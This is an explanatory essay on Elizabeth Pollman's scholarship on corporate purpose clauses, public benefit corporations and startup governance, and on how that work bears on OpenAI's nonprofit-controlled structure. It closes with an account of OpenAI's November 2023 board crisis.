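# Elizabeth Pollman's corporate law scholarship and OpenAI's mission-protecting structure

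## Who Elizabeth Pollman is and what the legal question is

Elizabeth Pollman is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies corporate law, the rules on how companies are formed, who runs them and whom those people answer to. She has spent her academic career on what a corporation is for, what rights it has, and how young technology companies govern themselves. A related question is whether a company's legal form can make it keep a safety mission under financial pressure to abandon it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the obvious test case because it began as a nonprofit with a mission to make advanced artificial intelligence safe and beneficial to everyone, and then sought investors. Pollman has published only a few paragraphs about OpenAI, but much of her general work concerns the same legal mechanisms that its founders, investors and critics have been fighting over.

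### Career and research

Pollman earned a bachelor's degree in anthropology at Stanford in 1999 and worked at a newspaper start-up before law school, according to Loyola Law School's *New Faculty Profile*. She earned her law degree at Stanford in 2005. She clerked for Judge Raymond Fisher of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and practised at the law firm Latham & Watkins in Silicon Valley and Los Angeles, where she handled transactions and business lawsuits. She became a fellow at Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance in 2009 and joined Loyola Law School in Los Angeles in the 2012–13 academic year. She moved to Penn in January 2020, according to Rotman School of Management's *Elizabeth Pollman*. She is now the Perry Golkin Professor of Law there and co-director of the Institute for Law and Economics, according to Penn Carey Law's *Faculty Awards*,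 and she sits on the American Bar Association's Corporate Laws Committee.

Her early articles concern corporate personhood, the legal device that lets a corporation own property, sue and claim constitutional rights in its own name. She asked whether a company has a constitutional right to privacy, and she and Margaret Blair argued that any constitutional rights corporations hold derive from those of the people involved in them. She later turned to startups. She and Jordan Barry introduced the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for businesses whose plans depend in large part on changing the law, as Uber's and Airbnb's did. She has also written about fraud at private companies, work summarised on *Elizabeth Pollman*, the page that collects her posts on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The main federal antifraud rule for securities applies to both private and public companies, but courts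 and scholars had looked almost entirely at public ones.

Pollman also writes about how startups end. *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (Pollman, 2025) describes the soft landings that let founders and staff "fail with honor", such as a sale to a buyer who mainly wants the employees. In an article on ESG (environmental, social and governance) investing, she argued that the label spread because its meaning was so flexible, and drew much of its criticism for the same reason. Corporate law scholars voted that article one of the ten best of 2024. Her work on purpose clauses and on the shifting balance of power inside startups is the closest to OpenAI's situation.

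### Who answers to whom in a corporation

A corporation comes into existence when its founders file a charter with a state. They use it to set out the company's purpose, its classes of stock and any special powers for particular people. The charter is public. Unlike promises on a website or in a founder's speech, it binds later managers until the people with power to amend it do so, which makes it the natural place to write down a mission.

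A company's board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. Most American startups incorporate in Delaware, which has few formal requirements for boards. Pollman (2024) points out in *Adventure Capital* that a single director is enough and that Delaware's statute does not require any director to be independent of the managers or the investors. Founders and investors negotiate the rest, and they usually renegotiate it each time the company raises money.

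Directors cannot so easily bargain away their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act carefully and loyally for the corporation and those it serves. In an ordinary business corporation, "those it serves" ultimately means shareholders. In the 2013 *Trados* case, which arose from the sale of a startup, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, declared that directors owe a duty to maximise value for the common shareholders. In a startup, these are typically the founders and employees, who get what is left after the holders of preferred stock, typically venture capital investors, have been paid. Pollman and other scholars have criticised the court's approach because it can lead to deals that leave everyone, taken together, worse off. But the dispute in *Trados* was over which investors the directors should favour, and did not involve customers or the public.

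When directors breach their duty, the injured party is the corporation, and its board would normally decide whether to sue. Because directors rarely sue themselves, the law allows shareholders to bring a derivative suit on the corporation's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the corporation. Only shareholders have this right, so an employee who owns no stock, or a member of the public who fears the company's product, cannot bring a derivative suit.

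Much then depends on how closely the court reviews the directors' decision. Under the "business judgment rule", a court defers to directors who informed themselves and had no personal stake in the outcome. Under the far stricter "entire fairness" standard, the directors have to show that they dealt fairly and reached a fair result. Pollman observes that startup boards often face the stricter standard because founders and investors with interests of their own hold the seats. She adds that startup disputes seldom reach court, because many of the companies fail before a lawsuit is worth bringing, and because suing hurts one's reputation in an industry where the same people do business with each other repeatedly.

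### One choice under three legal forms

Tern, an invented company, has built an AI system for designing proteins. Its testers find that the system sometimes helps users design toxins, and they need six months to fix this. A drug maker offers $200 million for access this month and will go to a rival if Tern waits. Tern's founders have always said publicly that safety comes first.

If Tern is an ordinary corporation and the board waits, shareholders can bring a derivative suit accusing the directors of throwing away $200 million. They would probably lose, because a poisoning traced to Tern could ruin it, and a court would defer to the directors' business reason for waiting. If the board takes the money, hardly anyone can challenge the decision on safety grounds. The testers and the public cannot sue over the directors' duties. A shareholder could, but would have to argue that the contract was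 bad for Tern, and the court would probably defer to the board on that too. People injured by a toxin could sue afterwards, and a regulator could step in if a statute covered the product, but those remedies come from other branches of law and do not depend on how Tern is organised. The ordinary corporate form therefore lets the directors be careful but does very little to require it. Shareholders also elect the directors, so if they dislike the delay they can vote in a board that will not wait.

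Suppose Tern is a public benefit corporation, or PBC, the Delaware for-profit form whose directors must balance shareholders' money, the interests of the people affected and a public benefit named in the charter. Waiting is now easier to defend, because the directors can say openly that they put safety ahead of revenue, without justifying the decision as a bet on long-run profit. Taking the money is also lawful, provided they really did weigh the danger. An objection published in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, goes a little too far in saying that a typical Delaware PBC answers only to its own board on whether it serves the public good. Shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty. But those shareholders stand to gain from the $200 million, and they elect the board as before. The person who fears the toxin has no more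 standing to sue than under the ordinary form.

A charity, by contrast, is a nonprofit corporation that may earn a surplus but has no owners to pay it to, and its directors owe their duty to the charitable purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case about a charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control such a body have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* explains that a business under a nonprofit has to put the mission ahead of commercial interests, while a PBC has to balance the two. If Tern were a charity devoted to safe biotechnology and its board waited, there would be no shareholders to complain about the lost contract. If the board signed, the state attorney general could object. California's attorney general, for example, oversees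 charities to ensure that they use their assets for their original purposes, and OpenAI needed that official's approval to restructure, according to Fortune's *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025).

So the charity is the only one of these forms that lets someone without a financial stake go to court to defend the mission. That protection can fail. An attorney general, busy with a whole state's business, may never hear of Tern's contract, and a judge might accept the board's argument, perhaps sincere, that $200 million would pay for a great deal of safety research. The larger problem is that a charity cannot sell investors a share of its profits, so if Tern needs billions of dollars for computers, the form that best protects its mission also makes that money hardest to raise.

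That difficulty explains the appeal of combining the forms, so that a charity chooses or directs the managers of a business. OpenAI has used versions of this structure since 2019. In the most recent, the OpenAI Foundation sits above a PBC, an arrangement that Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) assessed on behalf of critics of the change. In such a structure, the charity directors' practical ability to see and stop what the business does matters as much as their legal duty.

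### What Pollman has written about AI companies

Tern's story assumes that the people entitled to object know what the board is deciding. In a private company they often do not, which makes Pollman's one published discussion of OpenAI relevant. It takes up two paragraphs of *Adventure Capital*, a 2024 article in the *Southern California Law Review* on the history of venture capital and the law's response to it.

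A company that sells shares to the general public must publish a great deal about itself, and it faces securities class actions, short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) and a daily stock price. A private company avoids nearly all of this. Growing startups used to go public after a few years anyway because they needed the public's money. Then Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission gradually loosened the rules on private fundraising, and private capital became plentiful. Pollman cites figures showing that initial public offerings in the United States fell from an average of 310 a year between 1980 and 2000 to 99 a year between 2001 and 2012. As a result, large companies can operate for years with little disclosure and few outside checks, in what she calls "an enormous space in the private realm".

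She values that space because experiments need room, but she also sees its risks, and OpenAI is her "vivid example". In June 2023 Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI was better off private because, on the way to superintelligence, it was likely to make decisions that "public market investors would view very strangely". Pollman notes that in the same period he was touring the world's capitals to warn governments of an existential threat from AI, and he told the US Congress that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He had asked for regulation, then threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over new European Union rules, then backed down. In Pollman's view, backing down did not settle the questions the episode had raised about the dangers of the technology and about whether the people in charge of it meant what they said about welcoming regulation.

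The freedom from public investors that Altman cites as a reason to stay private would let OpenAI hold back a profitable product for safety's sake, but it would also let the company release a dangerous one with fewer outsiders in a position to notice. Pollman does not make this point herself. She writes that where regulators struggle and public-market protections are missing, much depends on a startup's internal governance. Her example of how badly that governance can fail is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 without ever having had a board of directors.

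The article does not mention OpenAI's nonprofit parent or its cap on investors' profits, the features that lawyers have since argued about most. It treats OpenAI as another privately held startup, and its sources on the company date from mid-2023, before the board crisis that November. Pollman does not conclude that corporate law should be the tool for controlling dangerous technology, so the article gives little support to the hope that the right charter will keep an AI developer safe. She warns that using corporate and securities law to regulate the harms of innovation "may be inefficient or worse", and calls for research first on which groups startups systematically harm and at what stage in a company's life a governance rule would do more good than damage.

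Pollman's other published remark on AI is one sentence at the end of her 2025 post on startup failure, where she writes that innovations such as AI raise new issues about designing structures that allow rapid growth "while tempering the potential dangers of technology on society". This comes close to describing OpenAI's problem, but she doesn't name a company or propose a structure. The rest of her recent work is on general corporate law. Penn Carey Law's *Content Posted in 2025* lists a piece on corporate purpose with Dorothy Lund and an article with Lori Will, *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control*. Pollman and Will (2025) argue that a shareholder without a majority should count as a company's controller only if the shareholder both owns a substantial stake and exercises general control over the company's conduct.

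Pollman's name appears in the debate over AI companies in other people's acknowledgements. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, thank her for comments, among many others. So does Gad Weiss (2026), who doubts that structures like OpenAI's can protect the public, because mission-minded outsiders on a startup's board often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to its founders and investors. These acknowledgements show that she read or discussed drafts, but not whether she agrees with them, and no confirmed press comment gives her view of OpenAI's structure. Her relevance to OpenAI therefore rests on her general scholarship, which other people apply to the company's nonprofit, investors and charter.

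## What a purpose clause and a benefit corporation can commit a company to

Pollman's history of the purpose clause is the part of her scholarship most relevant to the fight over OpenAI's mission. A purpose clause is the part of a charter that states what the corporation exists to do, and in most business charters it now says only that the company may do anything lawful. In *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*, Pollman (2021) disagrees with the many lawyers who dismiss the clause as a relic. She traces how it lost most of its force in the nineteenth century and identifies two uses it still has.

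### Charters granted one at a time

For most of the corporation's history, people who wanted to form one had to petition a king, a pope or a legislature. The ruler or legislature granted each charter separately and set the corporation's purpose in it. The charter of the monastery of Rebais, from 625, gave its monks the purpose of praying for the church, the king and the fatherland.

The Dutch East India Company's charter of 1602 is a fuller example. Its preamble describes how costly and difficult overseas trade had been for merchants, and how important it was to the prosperity of the United Netherlands. The States General, the Dutch parliament, then gave the merged company exclusive sailing and trading rights for a fixed period and set up a governing board of seventeen. American charters followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The founders of the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire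 insurer that became the first American business corporation in 1768, called insuring houses "so great and publick a good". In 1807 New York's legislature listed the kinds of insurance the new Phoenix Insurance Company could sell, and instructed courts to read its charter "benignly and favourably for every beneficial purpose".

Pollman argues that these clauses were useful because the members of a guild or trading company changed over time, and a lasting written purpose showed newcomers what they were joining and managers what they could not do with the property. There was hardly any general corporate law to set such limits. The clause also recorded a bargain with the state, which might grant a monopoly or the right to collect tolls in return for a bridge or a road. Pollman acknowledges that people at the time argued fiercely over whether the public gained from these bargains, and that charters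 often went to the politically connected.

One of the two legal doctrines that gave the purpose clause its force was "ultra vires", Latin for "beyond the powers", which barred a corporation from acting outside its stated purpose. Shareholders could have such an act set aside, or a court would treat it as void from the start. The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021) cite an English case in *Should Corporations have a Purpose?* in which the court held that a company formed to organise the Festival of Britain had no power to breed pigs. Early American shareholders had reason to care about such limits because many were local merchants and farmers who used the company's services.

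The other doctrine, "quo warranto" ("by what authority"), allowed the state to revoke the charter of a corporation that had abused or neglected its franchise. It is more relevant to a safety mission than ultra vires, because the worry is that an AI company will build AI carelessly, not that it lacks the power to build it, and ultra vires was never much use against a company that did its authorised work badly. But revoking the charter ended the corporation, and states seldom did it.

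### How purposes became "any lawful" business

Legislators who granted charters could sell favours with them. States responded by standardising the terms and then passing general incorporation statutes, which let anyone who met the requirements file a privately written charter. Connecticut's 1837 statute still required organisers to specify their purpose "distinctly and definitely", but its list of permitted businesses ended with "any other lawful business". By 1875 most such statutes allowed nearly all lawful businesses, though they commonly excluded banks and railroads.

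Businesses wanted the freedom too. The Pennsylvania Railroad's charter covered only rail transport inside Pennsylvania, but its managers wanted a national network. After years of lobbying, they persuaded the legislature to charter a holding company with general business purposes, and used it to buy lines in other states. Investors had also changed. Farmers had bought shares to get a bridge built, but investors who wanted a profit had less reason to care which business it came from. Narrow purpose clauses therefore failed partly because successful companies outgrew them, and a technology company whose products change every few months would outgrow one much sooner than the railroad did.

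As purpose clauses lost their specific content, companies expressed their values through brands, philanthropy and, by the 1980s, mission statements. Business owners also set up separate nonprofits, which took on some of the public purpose. The Rockefeller Foundation's 1913 charter, for instance, gives its purpose as promoting "the well-being of mankind throughout the world". OpenAI's structure somewhat resembles this older pattern, since it pairs a nonprofit that has a very broad mission with a business that earns the money, though Pollman does not draw the comparison.

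Her modern examples are companies famous for missions that their charters did not include. Ben & Jerry's first charter gave its purpose as making and selling ice cream and other food. When the multinational Unilever bought the company in 2000, Ben & Jerry's changed its purpose to "any lawful act or activity" and adopted a long mission statement about meeting human needs and ending injustice. Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops whose owners run it on Christian principles, has a seventeen-paragraph purpose clause that never mentions religion. Its religious commitment is in a separate, non-binding statement.

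Delaware still requires a purpose clause, but under the Delaware Code the clause can simply refer to any lawful act or activity. Delaware also keeps a reduced version of ultra vires. Under the statute quoted in *SEPTA v. Volgenau* (2012), an act is no longer invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to do it, but a stockholder can still ask a court to stop the act, and the corporation can sue directors for losses that an unauthorised act caused. The state attorney general can sue to block unauthorised business or dissolve the corporation, according to FindLaw's *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires*. These remedies are of little use when a charter authorises everything lawful, but a narrower charter would make them more useful. If the charter of Tern, the invented protein-design company, barred it from releasing any system that an outside laboratory had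 not tested, a shareholder could at least argue in court that an untested release was beyond its powers.

### Good faith and coordination

The first of Pollman's two modern uses for the clause comes from the word "lawful". Because the state charters corporations only for lawful purposes, Delaware courts have held that directors who knowingly have the company break the law breach their duty of good faith, even if doing so would be profitable. Directors must also make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring whether the company obeys the law, which lawyers call the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. For years, claims under this duty rarely succeeded, but Pollman points to newer decisions on food safety and drug trial rules in which the courts examined boards' conduct much more closely.

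This gives even the most generic charter some obligations to the public, but those obligations come from other law. Directors have to take compliance seriously if a statute requires an AI developer to test its models, but the word "lawful" does not prevent even a reckless release if no statute covers it. Pollman's good-faith argument therefore gives an AI company's mission no protection beyond existing legislation.

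Her other argument is about benefit corporations, whose charters must name a public benefit. B Lab, the nonprofit behind the form, drafted a model law under which these companies must pursue a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Delaware also requires its public benefit corporations to name at least one specific benefit. Pollman thinks it significant that social entrepreneurs chose the purpose clause when they could have chosen other tools. They wanted "credible commitments around which investors, employees, and customers could coordinate their activity".

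A purpose clause can commit a company to its mission without anyone going to court. An investor who reads that Tern exists to make biotechnology safe knows before buying that the company may turn down some profitable contracts, and can invest elsewhere if they object. A scientist who cares about safety may accept a lower salary to work there. Over time the company attracts people who accept the mission, and they can cite a fixed public text when they think managers are drifting from it. A mission statement is easier to ignore, because managers can rewrite it on their own.

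Pollman accepts that the benefit corporation statutes are broad and vague, and that many companies' purpose clauses are no more specific. A more specific clause makes managers easier to hold accountable but leaves them less room to adapt, as the railroads complained. She leaves open whether benefit corporations can find a workable balance.

### The pull towards shareholder value

Two years later she was less hopeful about how long such commitments last. Lund and Pollman (2023), in *Corporate Purpose*, describe a "duality" between law and public debate. Legally, each corporation chooses its own purpose, and Delaware's statute does not require a company to maximise profit. In public debate, however, people talk as though all corporations shared one purpose, and the dominant view for several decades has been that this purpose is shareholder value.

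That debate took its modern shape in 1932, when the law professor E. Merrick Dodd argued that the managers of giant companies should serve society as well as shareholders. Adolf Berle replied that nobody had a way to enforce such a duty, so managers released from their duty to shareholders would have enormous power and no guarantee of how they would use it. His objection applies well to AI, because a board that may invoke the good of humanity can justify a very wide range of decisions, including some that mainly suit the managers.

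Dodd's view prevailed for years, until the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 essay on the social responsibility of business, a body of economic theory about self-serving managers, and the takeovers of the 1980s, when a company that neglected its share price risked a hostile bid. Lund and Pollman call the resulting mixture of law, outside institutions and cultural attitudes the "corporate governance machine". They write that if the managers of General Motors announced a purpose that put customers and the environment first, powerful shareholders would still remind them to reconcile it with long-term value. Cadbury, the British chocolate maker, had been a national favourite for nearly two centuries when its shareholders approved a takeover by the American company Kraft, which soon closed some of its British factories.

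PBCs face much of the same pressure, because only their shareholders can vote or sue. Lund and Pollman conclude that "durable commitment" to anything beyond profit has been hard to achieve, and they are unsure whether legal reform could change that.

Whoever controls the votes therefore decides how much effect a mission written into a charter has. Those voters need not be ordinary investors. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon mention the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, where a nonprofit foundation owns about 25% of the shares but controls 70% of the votes. The company's articles contain only a mild promise to act responsibly, and the foundation's voting control probably protects that promise better than stronger wording would.

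### Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations

Delaware's corporate statute has eight short sections on PBCs, and ordinary corporate law governs everything else. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the charter to identify one or more specific public benefits. A benefit can be a positive effect on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders, or a "reduction of negative effects", which would include making a dangerous technology safer.

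Directors must balance this benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people affected, but the statute does not rank it against the other two. A board can therefore give safety a lot of weight or rather little and still be balancing all three.

Directors also get strong protection. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed, had no personal stake, and did not decide something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. If a director without a conflict fails to balance, that failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty in determining whether the company can shield the director from damages. The charter can reverse this last rule, so founders who wanted to give the mission more force could make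 a failure to balance a breach of loyalty, and directors could then have to pay damages themselves.

At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well it did. It does not have to publish the statement or hire an outside auditor unless its charter or bylaws require it to. If the company is private, the people its mission is supposed to protect may therefore never see the statement.

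To sue over the balancing duty, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion with a single class of stock, they would need about $2 billion of stock. If that company went public, they would need only $2 million. Going public exposes a mission to the pressures that Lund and Pollman describe, but it also lets far more people sue to defend it.

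Until 2020, a company needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to become a PBC or to stop being one. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) reported that Delaware had cut this to a majority. According to Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*, the reform also ended appraisal rights in such conversions, so dissenting shareholders can no longer demand a court-assessed price for their stock. The statute no longer has a special rule on exit, so the general rule for charter amendments applies. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it. A company can use the same procedure to rewrite its stated benefit while remaining a PBC.

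Founders can make a company's public benefit harder to change. If a charter requires a larger vote for some action, only that larger vote can remove the requirement. A company could require, say, 90% approval to change its public benefit, and a bare majority could not repeal that requirement first. The default rules are therefore a poor guide to how committed a particular PBC is, and a reader has to check its charter.

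### Commitment without an enforcer

In *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2020), Fisch and Davidoff Solomon doubt that the form commits a listed company to much. They find that shareholders have almost the same powers in a PBC as in an ordinary corporation, while a PBC's employees, customers and neighbours have none of them. The social commitment is therefore "only as strong as the willingness of its shareholders" to favour it.

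They add that the 2% threshold makes suing harder in a PBC than in an ordinary corporation. In a large listed company, they argue, only institutional investors are likely to hold that much, and fund managers with duties to their own clients will not sue to have money spent on something other than profit. This overstates the obstacle in Delaware because it leaves out the $2 million alternative for listed companies, but the argument is sound for a large private company. They also write, citing a model act, that these suits can produce a court order but no damages. Delaware's eight sections do not bar damages, though the protection for directors without a conflict makes a large award unlikely.

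Their evidence on the clauses is more damaging. They read the charters of 13 Delaware PBCs, including the three then listed on an exchange and the largest to have raised venture capital. Most of the stated purposes were too vague to check. The insurer Lemonade aims to be "the world's most loved insurance company", and the egg producer Vital Farms aims to bring joy to its customers. Only one of the 13, a lender to students from low-income backgrounds, had a purpose they considered measurable. The sample is small and they do not claim it is representative, but these companies had the most money at stake and presumably had good lawyers.

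The charter of Qwil, a payment company, shows another weakness. It authorises any lawful act and names a "material positive impact on society" as the company's specific benefit. Such a clause gives directors something to weigh but forbids nothing, so the surviving ultra vires remedies, which cover acts beyond a company's powers, would hardly ever apply.

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon support their case with two companies that came under pressure from investors. Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, went public in 2015 with a certificate from B Lab, a voluntary label separate from the PBC form. After weak results, shareholders pushed for change. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company laid off 8% of its staff and later gave up the certificate. Ben & Jerry's founders lacked majority control and could not block the sale to Unilever. In both cases investors overrode a company's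 founders or managers, but the cases are weaker evidence about PBCs because neither company was one at the time.

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon disagree with Pollman less than they appear to. She cites their finding about vague clauses in her article, and in their 2021 article they accept that a purpose can help people decide which companies to join and on what terms. They think a concrete charter provision would bind a company legally, though they observe that few companies have tried one. They deny that vague language can bind a company this way. They want PBCs to state goals that outsiders can measure and to say which goal comes first when two conflict.

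Pollman's argument is strongest when profit and mission roughly align. A public purpose clause then attracts suitable investors and staff, and there is little for a court to do. Her argument also explains why a company might adopt a charter provision that nobody expects to litigate. When a lucrative decision conflicts with the mission, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon's argument is stronger, because the people with the legal power to object are usually those who would profit from it. Employees can threaten to leave and customers can stop buying, but neither can make the board reverse its decision.

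A safety mission is an especially hard case for coordination because many of the people a dangerous AI system could hurt never chose to deal with the company. Pollman's participants are investors, employees and customers, who do make that choice and can read the charter first. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon list several ways to give outsiders a voice, including board seats or votes for people who are not shareholders, enforcement by state attorneys general, or a specialised regulator. They also suggest that courts could review a decision to abandon PBC status much as they review the sale of a company, requiring the board to show that leaving served both the stated purpose and the shareholders. Delaware's PBC provisions include none of these, so a company that wants such protection must write it into its own charter, usually while negotiating with the investors whose power it would limit.

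## Power in startups and OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

Whether founders can win such terms depends on who holds power in the startup at the time. In *Startup Governance*, Pollman (2019) argues that startups fit neither of the two standard models of a corporation. In the first, scattered shareholders own a public company whose managers may shirk or serve themselves. In the second, a few people own a private company and the majority shareholder may exploit the rest. A startup has several conflicts at once, rather than one main conflict, and the same people can be on different sides of them.

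### Overlapping roles and different kinds of stock

Founders, executives, investors and employees typically all own part of a startup, and all want a lucrative "exit", meaning a sale of the company or a public offering. But their roles overlap. A venture capitalist who takes a board seat is a shareholder the board answers to, a director with duties to the company, and a fund manager with duties to the fund's investors. Funds usually last ten years, and a director whose fund is near its end may want a quick sale that the company does not need.

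Pollman calls conflicts between shareholders, directors and managers "vertical". Replacing a founder is a common example. She cites a survey of 212 startups in which only half the founders were still chief executive by the third year. Founders are often replaced because the company has outgrown their skills. But a founder may be the person most likely to resist a plan that favours the investors, so dismissing the founder can benefit the investors and harm the company.

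"Horizontal" conflicts arise among shareholders who own different kinds of stock. Holders of preferred stock get their money back first in a sale, and they can usually convert their shares into common stock if that would be worth more. Suppose investors in a hypothetical company, Tern, paid $50 million for preferred stock that converts into half the company, and a buyer now offers $50 million. The investors would get all of it, and the founders and employees, who hold the common stock, would get nothing. If Tern waits, it has a 50% chance of selling for $120 million and a 50% chance of becoming worthless. In a $120 million sale, the investors would convert and take $60 million, so waiting is worth $30 million to them on average, and they prefer to sell now. Waiting is also worth $30 million on average to the common shareholders, so they prefer to wait. Waiting is worth $60 million in total,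 $10 million more than selling now, but a board that the investors control may still sell.

Common shareholders can also disagree with each other, which Pollman thinks even startup specialists have mostly overlooked. A founder might favour the sale because the buyer is offering a good job, while employees with worthless options would rather wait. None of these disagreements is about whether Tern's product is safe.

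### How the conflicts build up

A startup typically issues a new class of stock every 12 to 24 months, each with its own price and protections, and grants options to new employees as it grows. According to industry figures Pollman cites, employees, including founders, own the whole company at first, about 70% after the seed round and about 38% by the third main round of venture funding. A study of 116 private companies valued at over $1 billion found that they had eight classes of shares on average.

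The protections can be expensive for other shareholders. The payments company Square sold one series of preferred stock for $15.46 a share and promised its buyers at least $18.56 a share in a public offering. Square then went public at $9. To keep the promise, it had to issue about two common shares for each preferred one, which diluted the other shareholders.

Founders tend to lose control of the board as their companies raise more venture rounds. In one sample, they held 34% of the seats after the first round and 21% after the second. Founders can do better when investors compete to back them. Airbnb, for example, had a class of common stock with ten votes a share while it was still private. Investors can also exert control without board seats by providing money in stages, since a founder who misses targets may not get the next payment. Pollman notes that this discipline disappears when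 private money is plentiful.

Employees have little formal power, but startups depend on their skills. Startups short of cash pay them partly in options, and as those options vest, employees press for a chance to sell their shares. Some companies therefore let outside investors buy employees' shares long before an IPO or a sale of the company.

These conflicts arose together at Uber in 2017, when an early investor sued Travis Kalanick, its founder and former chief executive, over his power on the board. The settlement depended on a multi-billion-dollar investment led by SoftBank, which let some early investors and employees sell shares. Uber's board grew to 17 seats. Pollman observes that resolving one conflict brought in more people whose interests might later diverge.

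Pollman argues that startup directors with overlapping roles, under pressure to produce growth, may be weak monitors, whereas earlier scholars expected venture capitalists to monitor startups closely because their own money was at risk. She doubts that more independent directors would solve the problem, and she warns that startup governance may not do enough to limit the harm that growing companies do to society. She proposes changing the law so that directors owe their duties to the corporation itself, on behalf of all its participants. This is broader than the *Trados* court's focus on common shareholders, but it leaves out members of the public who have no part in the company.

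Pollman's 2019 article mentions the business model of venture funds, but her 2025 piece makes it a main explanation of why investors press promising companies to grow so fast. Venture returns follow a "power law", in which a few enormous successes account for most of a fund's profit. A fund can lose no more than it invested in a company, while a winner may return many times that amount, so fund managers worry more about missing a winner than about any single failure. The resulting pressure to grow is more worrying at an AI developer, because a failure the fund can absorb might also injure people who never invested.

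### OpenAI's capped-profit structure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019, its leaders had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, and they wanted to raise the money without giving investors control. They created a for-profit subsidiary that could offer financial stakes to investors and employees, and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. TIME reported that the directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders, and that Altman had helped design the arrangement.

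The term "aligned structuring" refers to dividing control and financial rights so that a startup takes account of the people its product affects. If the same people hold the votes and collect the profits, they have a strong incentive to release a lucrative product even when others bear the risk. OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, therefore gave some control to people who would not profit from a release.

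The other part of OpenAI's design was a cap on profits. OpenAI limited its first outside investors to 100 times what they had put in and expected to set lower multiples for later ones. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

A 100-times cap on returns is very high even for venture capital. Pollman's examples of spectacular successes include Sequoia Capital's $60 million investment in WhatsApp, which returned about 50 times the money when Facebook bought the company. Sequoia would have kept all of it under such a cap. OpenAI's cap, which it abandoned in 2025, could have mattered a lot if the company had become extraordinarily valuable, as its founders thought possible. Until then, its investors had much the same reason to want growth as investors in any other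 startup. The nonprofit board was therefore almost the only protection for the mission in everyday decisions.

### The crisis, 17 to 22 November 2023

By November 2023 this board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; its president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Microsoft had no seat, although it had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2023).

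Some directors had come to distrust what Altman told them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that in winter 2022 he said a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Directors were also surprised to find that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he maintained that he did not benefit from it. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also had doubts about his leadership, and she, Toner and Sutskever began to document what he did. On 16 November, the board voted to dismiss him.

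The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November and named Murati interim chief executive. O'Brien (2023) reported the board's explanation that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Microsoft appeared surprised. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chair, resigned within hours. The directors were reluctant to explain further, so employees and investors had to judge the dismissal with very little evidence.

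Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed for Altman's return. Late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday 20 November, most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Greg Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the podcast Jawbreaker, more than 700 eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who had helped bring about Altman's dismissal. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for all OpenAI employees.

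OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return late on 21 November, California time. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of the new board. Its other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer on the board, and Altman rejoined it the following March. Sutskever lost his seat but stayed at the company until May 2024, when he left to start Safe Superintelligence, according to Fortune (2024).

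The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. The reviewers did not find that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had caused it. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

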